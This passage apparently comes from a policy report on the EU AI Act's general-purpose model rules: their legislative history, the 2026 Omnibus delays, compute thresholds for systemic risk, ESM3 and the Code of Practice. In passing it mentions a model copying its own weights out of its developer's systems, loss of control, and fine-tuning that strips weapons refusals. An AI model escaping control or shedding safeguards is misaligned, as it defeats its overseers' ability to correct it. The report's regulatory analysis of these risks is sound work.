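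The governments' main justification was a fairer division of work between companies that make models and companies that build on them. OpenAI did not want a model to be classed as high-risk based on what customers might do with it. In a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Critics on the other side thought Article 4c was too generous to developers. In April 2023, a group of researchers including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, argued that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The group was mostly concerned about discrimination, privacy and the concentration of power, and neither it nor the Council made catastrophic risk its main argument.

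National ambassadors approved the text on 18 November 2022, settling the governments' approach to general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that introduced most people to it, on 30 November. Ministers adopted the text as the Council's position on 6 December.

### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament had not yet settled its position by January 2023, when ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The committee on the internal market and consumer protection and the committee on civil liberties handled the Act jointly. Their lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Benifei, Tudorache and other members of Parliament replied with their own letter in April.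 They found parts of the institute's letter alarmist but shared its central concern, and promised that the Act would include rules designed for foundation models.

Parliament used "foundation model" to mean a model trained on broad data at large scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the duties on such models perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Parliament adopted them on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, reported.

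Under Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a provider's duties no longer depended on the model's intended purpose. Providers had to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and they had to involve independent experts. They also had to document the risks they could not remove, run a quality-management system and register the model in an EU database. The model needed appropriate levels of performance, predictability and "corrigibility", a term dropped from the final Act that AI safety researchers use to mean that people can correct a system or shut it down.

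These duties applied before release, whether a company supplied the model alone or inside a product. *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, concluded that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the text had already been law.

Parliament changed the object of regulation but kept much of product law, including duties triggered by placing something on the market, documentation and a quality-management system. However, it justified its rules mainly on the basis of fundamental rights. Civil-society groups and academics had complained that the product-safety approach neglected harm to individuals and groups. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes Parliament's work in 2023 as an attempt to reframe the Act in response. The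 paper also cites Kai Zenner, an adviser to a Christian Democrat member, who said that Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain from model to finished product. Testing a model early could, for example, catch a language bias before it spread to every product built on the model. Article 28b did not list catastrophic risk, but its general references to safety were broad enough to include it.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In June more than 150 executives, including some from Renault and Heineken, warned that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

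### The French, German and Italian paper

In October 2023 negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission were working towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes the tiered system as already agreed. France, Germany and Italy then opposed this approach. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that on 18 November they circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act.

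France, Germany and Italy based their 2023 paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on the claim that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose systems but wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would have to write a model card describing what a model can do, its limits and the tests they had run on it. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and they would be introduced only if developers repeatedly broke the codes of conduct and a further impact assessment supported sanctions. The governments also opposed dividing models into two tiers.

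The justification was industrial competitiveness. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quoted Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, as saying Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. France had Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

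Yet the three governments also used the language of product safety. They began their paper by promising citizens "protection and confidence in the AI products distributed on the single market". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the argument more fully in public the same month, writing that the Act had started as a product-safety text, that such laws were good for consumers, and that product safety should remain its only subject. He compared regulating a model apart from its use to regulating the programming language C because people write malware in it.

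This is the clearest case in the Act's history of the product framing affecting the debate over models, and it worked against the model rules. If the law exists to make finished products safe, it seems consistent to leave out a component with no fixed use. But the framing is probably not why France, Germany and Italy changed position. All three had voted for Article 4b a year earlier, when the Act was just as plainly a product-safety law, and that article applied even to a general-purpose system supplied as a pre-trained model. In the meantime, developers had emerged in France and Germany that the two governments hoped would become national champions.

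Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that a parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war". ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International's head, Agnès Callamard, rejected the choice between innovation and regulation as false. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government to object.

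### The two-tier compromise

By then the Commission had offered a weaker version of the tiered system, and Spain, which chaired the Council, drafted a text based on it. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue*, dated 28 November 2023, proposed basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". Spain reassured the other governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations" and that providers could comply through codes of practice. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise, because Spain thought rules on models needed more central oversight than national market surveillance could give.

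Negotiators reached agreement between 6 and 8 December, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. The Spanish draft had required every provider to evaluate its model, but the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) lists evaluation among the duties for systemic-risk models only. Negotiators also cut the computing threshold for that class to a tenth of the draft's figure, which brought in more models. The draft had counted "risks to national security" as systemic risks, even though the law excludes national security. The final definition refers to public security instead and adds fundamental rights.

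Parliament got binding duties on the models themselves, including the duty to publish a summary of training content. Article 4b survived mostly as the duty to give information to companies further down the chain. France, Germany and Italy lost on the two tiers and on self-regulation, but codes became the main way to comply and sanctions were delayed. According to the Council's analysis, legislators gave model providers an additional grace period, with no fines during the first year after their duties applied. Fines could therefore begin only in August 2026, a date the Omnibus later left unchanged.

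Catastrophic risk entered the Act at this point, with little public argument. World leaders had discussed it at Bletchley a month earlier, and in September Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had quoted a warning about the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to Parliament. The Act's articles mention neither weapons nor loss of control. Both appear in an explanatory recital on systemic risk, and negotiators were still aligning the recitals with the articles in January 2024. The duties therefore rest on general terms such as "public health" and "public security", and their link to mass-casualty weapons depends on that recital.

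BEUC, the consumer organisation, said in December 2023 that the deal protected consumers too little and regulated the models behind chatbots too lightly. Parliament nevertheless approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The four approaches differ most in what they regulated and why:

| Text | What it regulated | Main justification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, Article 4b (December 2022) | General-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses | Fair division of duties along the supply chain | The Act's ordinary penalties |
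| Parliament, Article 28b (June 2023) | Foundation models, before release | Fundamental rights, health, safety, democracy | The Act's fines |
| French, German and Italian paper (November 2023) | Model cards under codes of conduct | European competitiveness | None at first |
| Compromise (December 2023) | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those posing systemic risk | A mixture, with catastrophic risk in the recitals | Fines after a one-year grace period |

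### What the AI Omnibus changed

Two years later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act so that the high-risk rules would start once standards or other support tools were available. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, delaying the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

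The legislators explain the delay in recital 40 of the European Union's amending regulation. They say that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, that the national authorities meant to supervise companies were set up late, and that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much.

The lack of standards was a problem because it left each company to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, so the experts began writing against a draft that was still changing. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. The subject was also harder to standardise than the physical safety of a toy. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for Parliament's industry committee, argues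 that the Act stretches product-safety logic into areas such as human rights, where ordinary conformity checks may not work well.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus takes machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. It narrows the definition of a safety component and lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate existing product rules. It also contains the ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted text.

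The 2026 amendments barely changed the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give a code of practice general validity, and must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The AI Office now has exclusive supervision of many systems that companies build on their own models, and was promised adequate resources. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the duties on models already applied and that the Omnibus did not suspend them.

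### Why the model rules kept their date

Missing standards explain why the high-risk rules were postponed, but they do not fully explain why the model rules kept their dates, since no harmonised standards exist for models either. Model providers had the Code of Practice, which most of the large developers had signed. It is legally weaker than a standard and, according to recital 41, gives no presumption of conformity. The model rules also needed no national authorities, because the AI Office was already in place. The high-risk rules depended on standards bodies, notified bodies and 27 governments all being ready at about the same time.

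The model duties already applied, which mattered somewhat because companies had written their documentation and suspending rules a year after they took effect would have been awkward. But the Omnibus weakened another rule already in force, the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. Legislators could also have pleased the industry without suspending the model duties. They were already amending the article that sets the dates, and could have extended the grace period for fines.

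The number of companies affected is a better explanation. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, many of them small. The Commission collected hundreds of responses to its consultations, held a separate panel for small firms, and estimated that the Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. Few of the companies that complained about the high-risk rules build large models. Many buy access to them and benefit when the developer has to supply documentation. Graux and colleagues add that the EU's digital rules may burden European small firms and start-ups more than multinationals, many of which are based outside the EU. Postponing enforcement against a handful of mostly American developers would have done little for the firms the Omnibus was meant to help.

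Industry pressure contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* traces the proposal to complaints from companies and Member States about missing standards. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for more: a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the model rules. The Commission refused, and the model duties began a month later. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules alone. He said the codes of practice had helped clarify what developers had to do. The Omnibus likewise delayed the high-risk rules but not the model duties.

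American pressure explains the outcome even less well. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. In November, days after the Omnibus proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel tariffs to softer EU digital rules. Washington complained largely about burdens on American technology companies, and the model rules fall mainly on such companies. If those complaints had driven the Omnibus, the model rules should have been among the first to be relaxed. The pressure may have increased general support for simplification, and it could still influence how firmly the AI Office uses its powers, but it did not determine which dates moved.

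Political support for rules on the most capable models is the hardest explanation to assess. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and recent public concern about AI acting outside human control. But Parliament and Council had already adopted the Omnibus on 8 July, so the announcement is weak evidence of their motives. In its proposal, the Commission cited cost and readiness and did not compare the dangers of models and high-risk systems. It also had an institutional reason to leave the date unchanged, since it would enforce the rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, observes that the Omnibus gave the Office more work while it remained short of staff, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of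 strengthening supervision of the largest models.

The most plausible explanation is that the Code, the single supervisor and the small number of regulated firms together made the model rules easy to keep, while the high-risk rules had become hard to apply on time. Political support may have helped, but these factors can explain the outcome without it.

### What the Omnibus says about consumer framing

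The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the model rules, probably because the model rules had a finished code and one central supervisor, while the high-risk rules needed seven standards and 27 authorities. Job applicants and borrowers will wait until at least December 2027 for the high-risk rules to protect them, while the AI Office can already act over the risk of AI-assisted weapons. Campaigners for frontier rules could read this as proof that duties on catastrophic risk are more durable than consumer protection, but the practical differences between the two sets of rules make that a weak inference.

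The new ban on intimate images also counts against that reading. Legislators added it to the Omnibus, a law meant to reduce burdens, and it applied within five months of that law entering into force. The victims were identifiable people, and the harm could be described without a technical standard. Legislators were evidently still willing in 2026 to vote for protecting individuals from a harmful product.

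The Omnibus also does not support the possible objection that consumer framing makes catastrophic risk invisible and therefore easy to drop. The Commission's August announcement begins with requirements that chatbots identify themselves and deepfakes be labelled, and mentions weapons and loss of control only later, but the powers over systemic risk took effect on the same day.

The episode counts against the product-safety technique, since the high-risk rules built on it were the ones that were not ready. The duties on models avoided the delay because they relied on a code that developers helped to write and on the AI Office in Brussels, neither of which came from product-safety law. The Omnibus did not propose weakening the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so Parliament and Council have not yet had to decide whether they would defend it.

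## Which models count as posing systemic risk

The Omnibus left the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk unchanged, but that duty covers only a few dozen models. It applies to general-purpose models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models or whose impact is equivalent. The conditions that come from internal-market law exclude fairly little. The larger gaps in coverage of catastrophic risks come from limiting the duty to general-purpose models and to the most advanced ones, and the treaty required neither limit.

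### What makes a model general-purpose

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It does not specify how much generality is "significant" or how many distinct tasks make a "wide range".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is usually called its training compute. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle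 what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute threshold is a proxy for model size. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

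The criterion is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold. Chess programs and weather models normally don't qualify, however much compute they use.

### The definition of systemic risk

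Point 65 of Article 3 sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers.

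High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It is less clear when a risk is "specific" to them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) considers three readings. The first requires whole categories of risk to be new, so almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, so nearly everything would qualify, including ordinary text generation. The third, which the paper reluctantly concludes is what the law means, requires the most advanced models to make the risk significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Recital 110 supports this reading, since it describes systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities. On this reading,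 a model's help with a poisoning would not be a systemic risk, however dangerous, if every model of the past three years gave the same help.

The condition about the Union market is the clearest sign of the Act's basis in Article 114. Hacker and colleagues suggest that it may come from this treaty basis and the Act's roots in product safety. They would read "market" broadly, as a space that EU law shapes and that includes fundamental rights, because a purely economic reading would leave out harms such as discrimination. Article 114 did not require the condition, however, since the Digital Services Act has the same treaty basis and its rules on systemic risk do not mention market impact. A 2010 EU financial regulation had already defined systemic risk partly by its consequences for the internal market.

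The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market makes little difference for the worst disasters inside the EU. An engineered epidemic that killed tens of thousands of people would close borders and factories, so its effect on public health would also affect the market. But the requirement could exclude grave harm that stays local or happens elsewhere. A chemical attack that killed three hundred people in one city might not have a significant impact on the EU market as a whole. An attack on another continent might not either, even if the attackers used a model that is also sold in Europe.

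The value-chain condition also resembles product law, because it describes a defect in a component that ends up in every product made with it. A provider would have only a weak argument that the definition excludes risks from stolen weights (the file of a model's parameters) or from a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. Neither the thief nor the escaped model is part of any value chain, but the definition requires only that the risk *can* spread along the chain, and a capability that is dangerous in a thief's hands is usually present in every copy the developer supplies. Recital 110 mentions weapons development and loss of control. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's escape with its own parameters as a serious incident that a provider must report.

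These conditions matter less for classification than their place in the definition suggests, because Article 51 of the Act does not repeat them. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model unless its provider shows that it should not. Hacker and colleagues object that this would cover a model with near-perfect safeguards even if it posed no systemic risk. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it sees them as the provider's way of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission's approach is safer, because otherwise a company could use its safeguards to escape the supervision that would check whether they work.

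### The threshold and its arithmetic

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text in force since the Omnibus.

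For many large language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the model. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

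6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. A provider can also start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Using the figures for Nvidia's H100 chip in the Commission's own example (989 trillion operations per second, half of them achieved), 10,000 chips would need about 84 days for this model. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the model would fall just short. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so the true figure could still be above the line.

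A provider must count the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, and for generating synthetic data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate a larger model's answers, the compute used to train the larger model does not count either. A developer can therefore distil a capable small model from a very large one and report a modest compute total.

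### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power before a large training run, so the guidelines expect them to estimate how much the model will use before the run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. Ordinary product law has no similar requirement, so a toymaker, for example, does not have to tell anyone that it is about to start production.

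With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model does not exist yet, to show that the model will not be among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines do not address a provider that admits its model is highly capable but argues that the model has too few customers to have a significant impact on the Union market. The market condition could be most harmful in this situation, since a model with few customers may still be very dangerous.

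The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover a model's number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

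Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so this report relies on outside estimates. Few developers disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, searches the releases of companies with enough hardware for models that score as well on benchmarks as those it knows to be above the compute threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, estimated that around 25 models were above the threshold in 2025. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI's May 2026 update counted more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

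### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Act does not specify when a firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on about five trillion tokens by the same formula. A modifier that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, though its documentation need only cover the modification.

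A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the general threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In the example, that is only 1.4 trillion tokens, so a firm without this information reaches the limit sooner than one that has it.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit of one-third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly meant for the future. But some dangerous modifications fall far below the limit, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons. The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the test includes a change in systemic risk. Its reasoning also puts some responsibility on the original developer. The Commission chose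 this limit because a developer cannot reasonably foresee what very large modifications will do, which implies that the developer should foresee what small ones will do.

### An uncertain category and a moving yardstick

Carey argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" mostly as a placeholder for what nobody yet knows about these models. In finance, the 2008 crisis showed how one failure leads to others, whereas most of the harms attributed to general-purpose models are still speculative. Carey also considers the definition circular, because it equates high-impact capabilities with whatever the best models can do. The threshold is based on earlier models, and a model below it may be dangerous if someone builds it into critical infrastructure. Because the Act does not settle which risks count as systemic, developers help decide this through the Code of Practice.

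Much of Carey's criticism is right, but it assumes the threshold does more than it does. The threshold determines which providers must report to the AI Office, and they can calculate whether they meet it before training begins, which gives them more certainty than most of Chapter V does. Compute also predicts capability to some degree. Epoch AI defends it as a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. The open definition of risk also has an advantage, since a closed list written in December 2023 would have covered only the dangers negotiators had in mind at the time. Carey's stronger point is about companies' influence over what counts as systemic risk, and the definition does little to address it.

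The reference to the "most advanced" models is a more serious problem. The European Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise. Hacker and colleagues warn that models will lose their classification as newer ones overtake them, even though their risks have not changed. This overstates the risk that models already above 10^25 FLOP will lose their classification, because their training compute does not decrease and the Commission judges a provider's arguments against the state of the art at the time of notification.

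The rules are more likely to miss new models. Suppose that in 2028 better methods let a small company match the best models of 2026 with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model would be under the threshold and well behind the most advanced models, so the systemic-risk duties would probably not apply, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon as much as the 2026 models that had been subject to them. The Commission could consider designating it, but would again have to find it equivalent to the most advanced models, unless its impact was enough to qualify it.

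One argument for letting the threshold rise is that if capabilities at the 2026 level were available from dozens of sources in 2028, supervising one more developer would add little protection, and the AI Office has few staff. That may be good enough for most software risks, but it is a poor argument for pathogens, because a model that can help someone culture one does not become safer when a better model exists. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then separately state which providers have duties, based on compute, benchmark level, release date or company size. This would at least make clear that raising the threshold is a decision about resources, whereas the present wording presents it as a fact about risk.

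### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The two laws share a treaty basis and a term, but they use the term differently:

| | AI Act, Chapter V | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
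| What systemic risk means | One general definition | A list without a definition: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; public health, minors and gender-based violence |
| Impact on the Union market | Required | Not mentioned |
| How the risk spreads | Down the value chain into products | Among a platform's users |

The Digital Services Act bases its threshold on the number of users, which suits platforms because most of the harm they do depends on how many people use them. That threshold does not change when a rival develops better technology.

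The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, separates the dangers of wide use from those of advanced capability. A politically biased chatbot need not be especially capable to do harm, but it matters only if millions of people use it. Ordinary use is almost certainly causing such harms already, but the researchers do not think that reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A model that helps with a chemical or biological weapon must be capable, but it needs perhaps a single user to be dangerous. A threshold of 45 million users would therefore miss a highly capable model sold to a few hundred laboratories, while a compute threshold would probably catch it.

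The AI Act is meant to cover risks from both a model's capabilities and its reach, but its provisions are not entirely consistent on whether reach alone is enough. Recital 111 treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives, and Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the number of business users and registered end-users. Article 3, however, defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model does not have. A provider designated for its model's reach alone would have a good argument in court, because recitals cannot override articles.

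### ESM3 and specialised biological models

ESM3 is a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's service, which filters for safety.

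In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared the model's abilities with seven steps that an attacker would have to complete to use a biological weapon. They judged that access to ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They ran no experiments to test these qualitative judgements, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to real-world risk, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and skill. The paper is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of danger from ESM3 itself.

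The Commission can designate ESM3 under Article 51 only if it is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues find arguments for and against this in the Act. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, can perform several distinct tasks in protein science, and handles biological sequences, which Annex XIII mentions as a kind of input and output. But the guidelines focus on models that generate human language, or images or video from text, and exclude models built specifically to simulate physical systems.

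The open version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, may fail the compute test as well as the language test. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, above the 10^23 indicator. But applying the Commission's formula to their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, unless the model was trained on the same data many times. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version.

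The rest of the Act does not cover ESM3 either. Annex III does not list biological design among the high-risk uses, and Chapter V covers only general-purpose models. Neither therefore covers a dangerous specialised tool of this kind, even if it is on the Union market.

Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly enough to include versatility within one science, and then designate ESM3. The Commission could also drop the language criterion from its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council. Either step would stretch the meaning of "wide range of distinct tasks", and a provider could challenge it in court. A sounder but slower option would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on goods with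 both civilian and military uses. Those controls would address transfers abroad but do little about an attacker already inside the EU.

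## What the systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice require

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the basic duties for general-purpose models, on documentation, copyright and training content, and Article 55 adds four more for systemic-risk models. The first two chapters of the Code of Practice, on transparency and copyright, set out routine steps for meeting most of Article 53. The provider fills in a standard form, responds within 14 days to questions from companies that build on the model, and keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after release. Its web crawlers must respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs and must not bypass paywalls.

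Article 55 is harder to satisfy. Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate its model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

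These few lines don't specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or when a report is due. The Code's third chapter, Safety and Security, fills these gaps with ten commitments. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website. Zacherl was one of nine chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting over nine months, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They assumed when writing the chapter that only five to fifteen companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

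### What following the Code proves

Under Article 55(2), only providers that follow a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, and only as far as the standard covers their duties. A provider "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard is published. Under the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

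Descriptions of the Code often miss this distinction. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) states that the Code "mandates" a continuous cycle of risk management, although no company has to sign it. The opposite mistake is to treat a signature as a guarantee of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encourages this mistake by stating that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code". The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, but they have not promised to accept every signatory's evidence.

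Signing still has practical value because the European Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement, for signatories, on whether they adhere to the Code, so they know in advance what officials will look for. Missing one of the Code's measures does not in itself break the law, because the legal duty remains Article 55, but the signatory would then have to explain how it met that duty another way.

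### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed at the start. The European Commission's list had grown to 28 by April 2026, then shrank to 21 by September after eight small firms left and one joined. The Commission's page does not include a reason, though some of the eight may never have had a general-purpose model to which the duties applied. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists, and none of the large Chinese developers is on either.

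Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign anything. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complaining of legal uncertainty and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about the detail, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, forecasts or the duties of a company's board. But the duty to "assess and mitigate" is vague and needs a practical meaning. Meta is free to propose a different meaning from the Code's, but it must still fulfil the duty.

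### The framework

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a 400-billion-parameter model using compute well over the threshold. Larkfield has signed the Code and plans to sell access through its own service while keeping the weights private. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and intends to release the model on 1 September.

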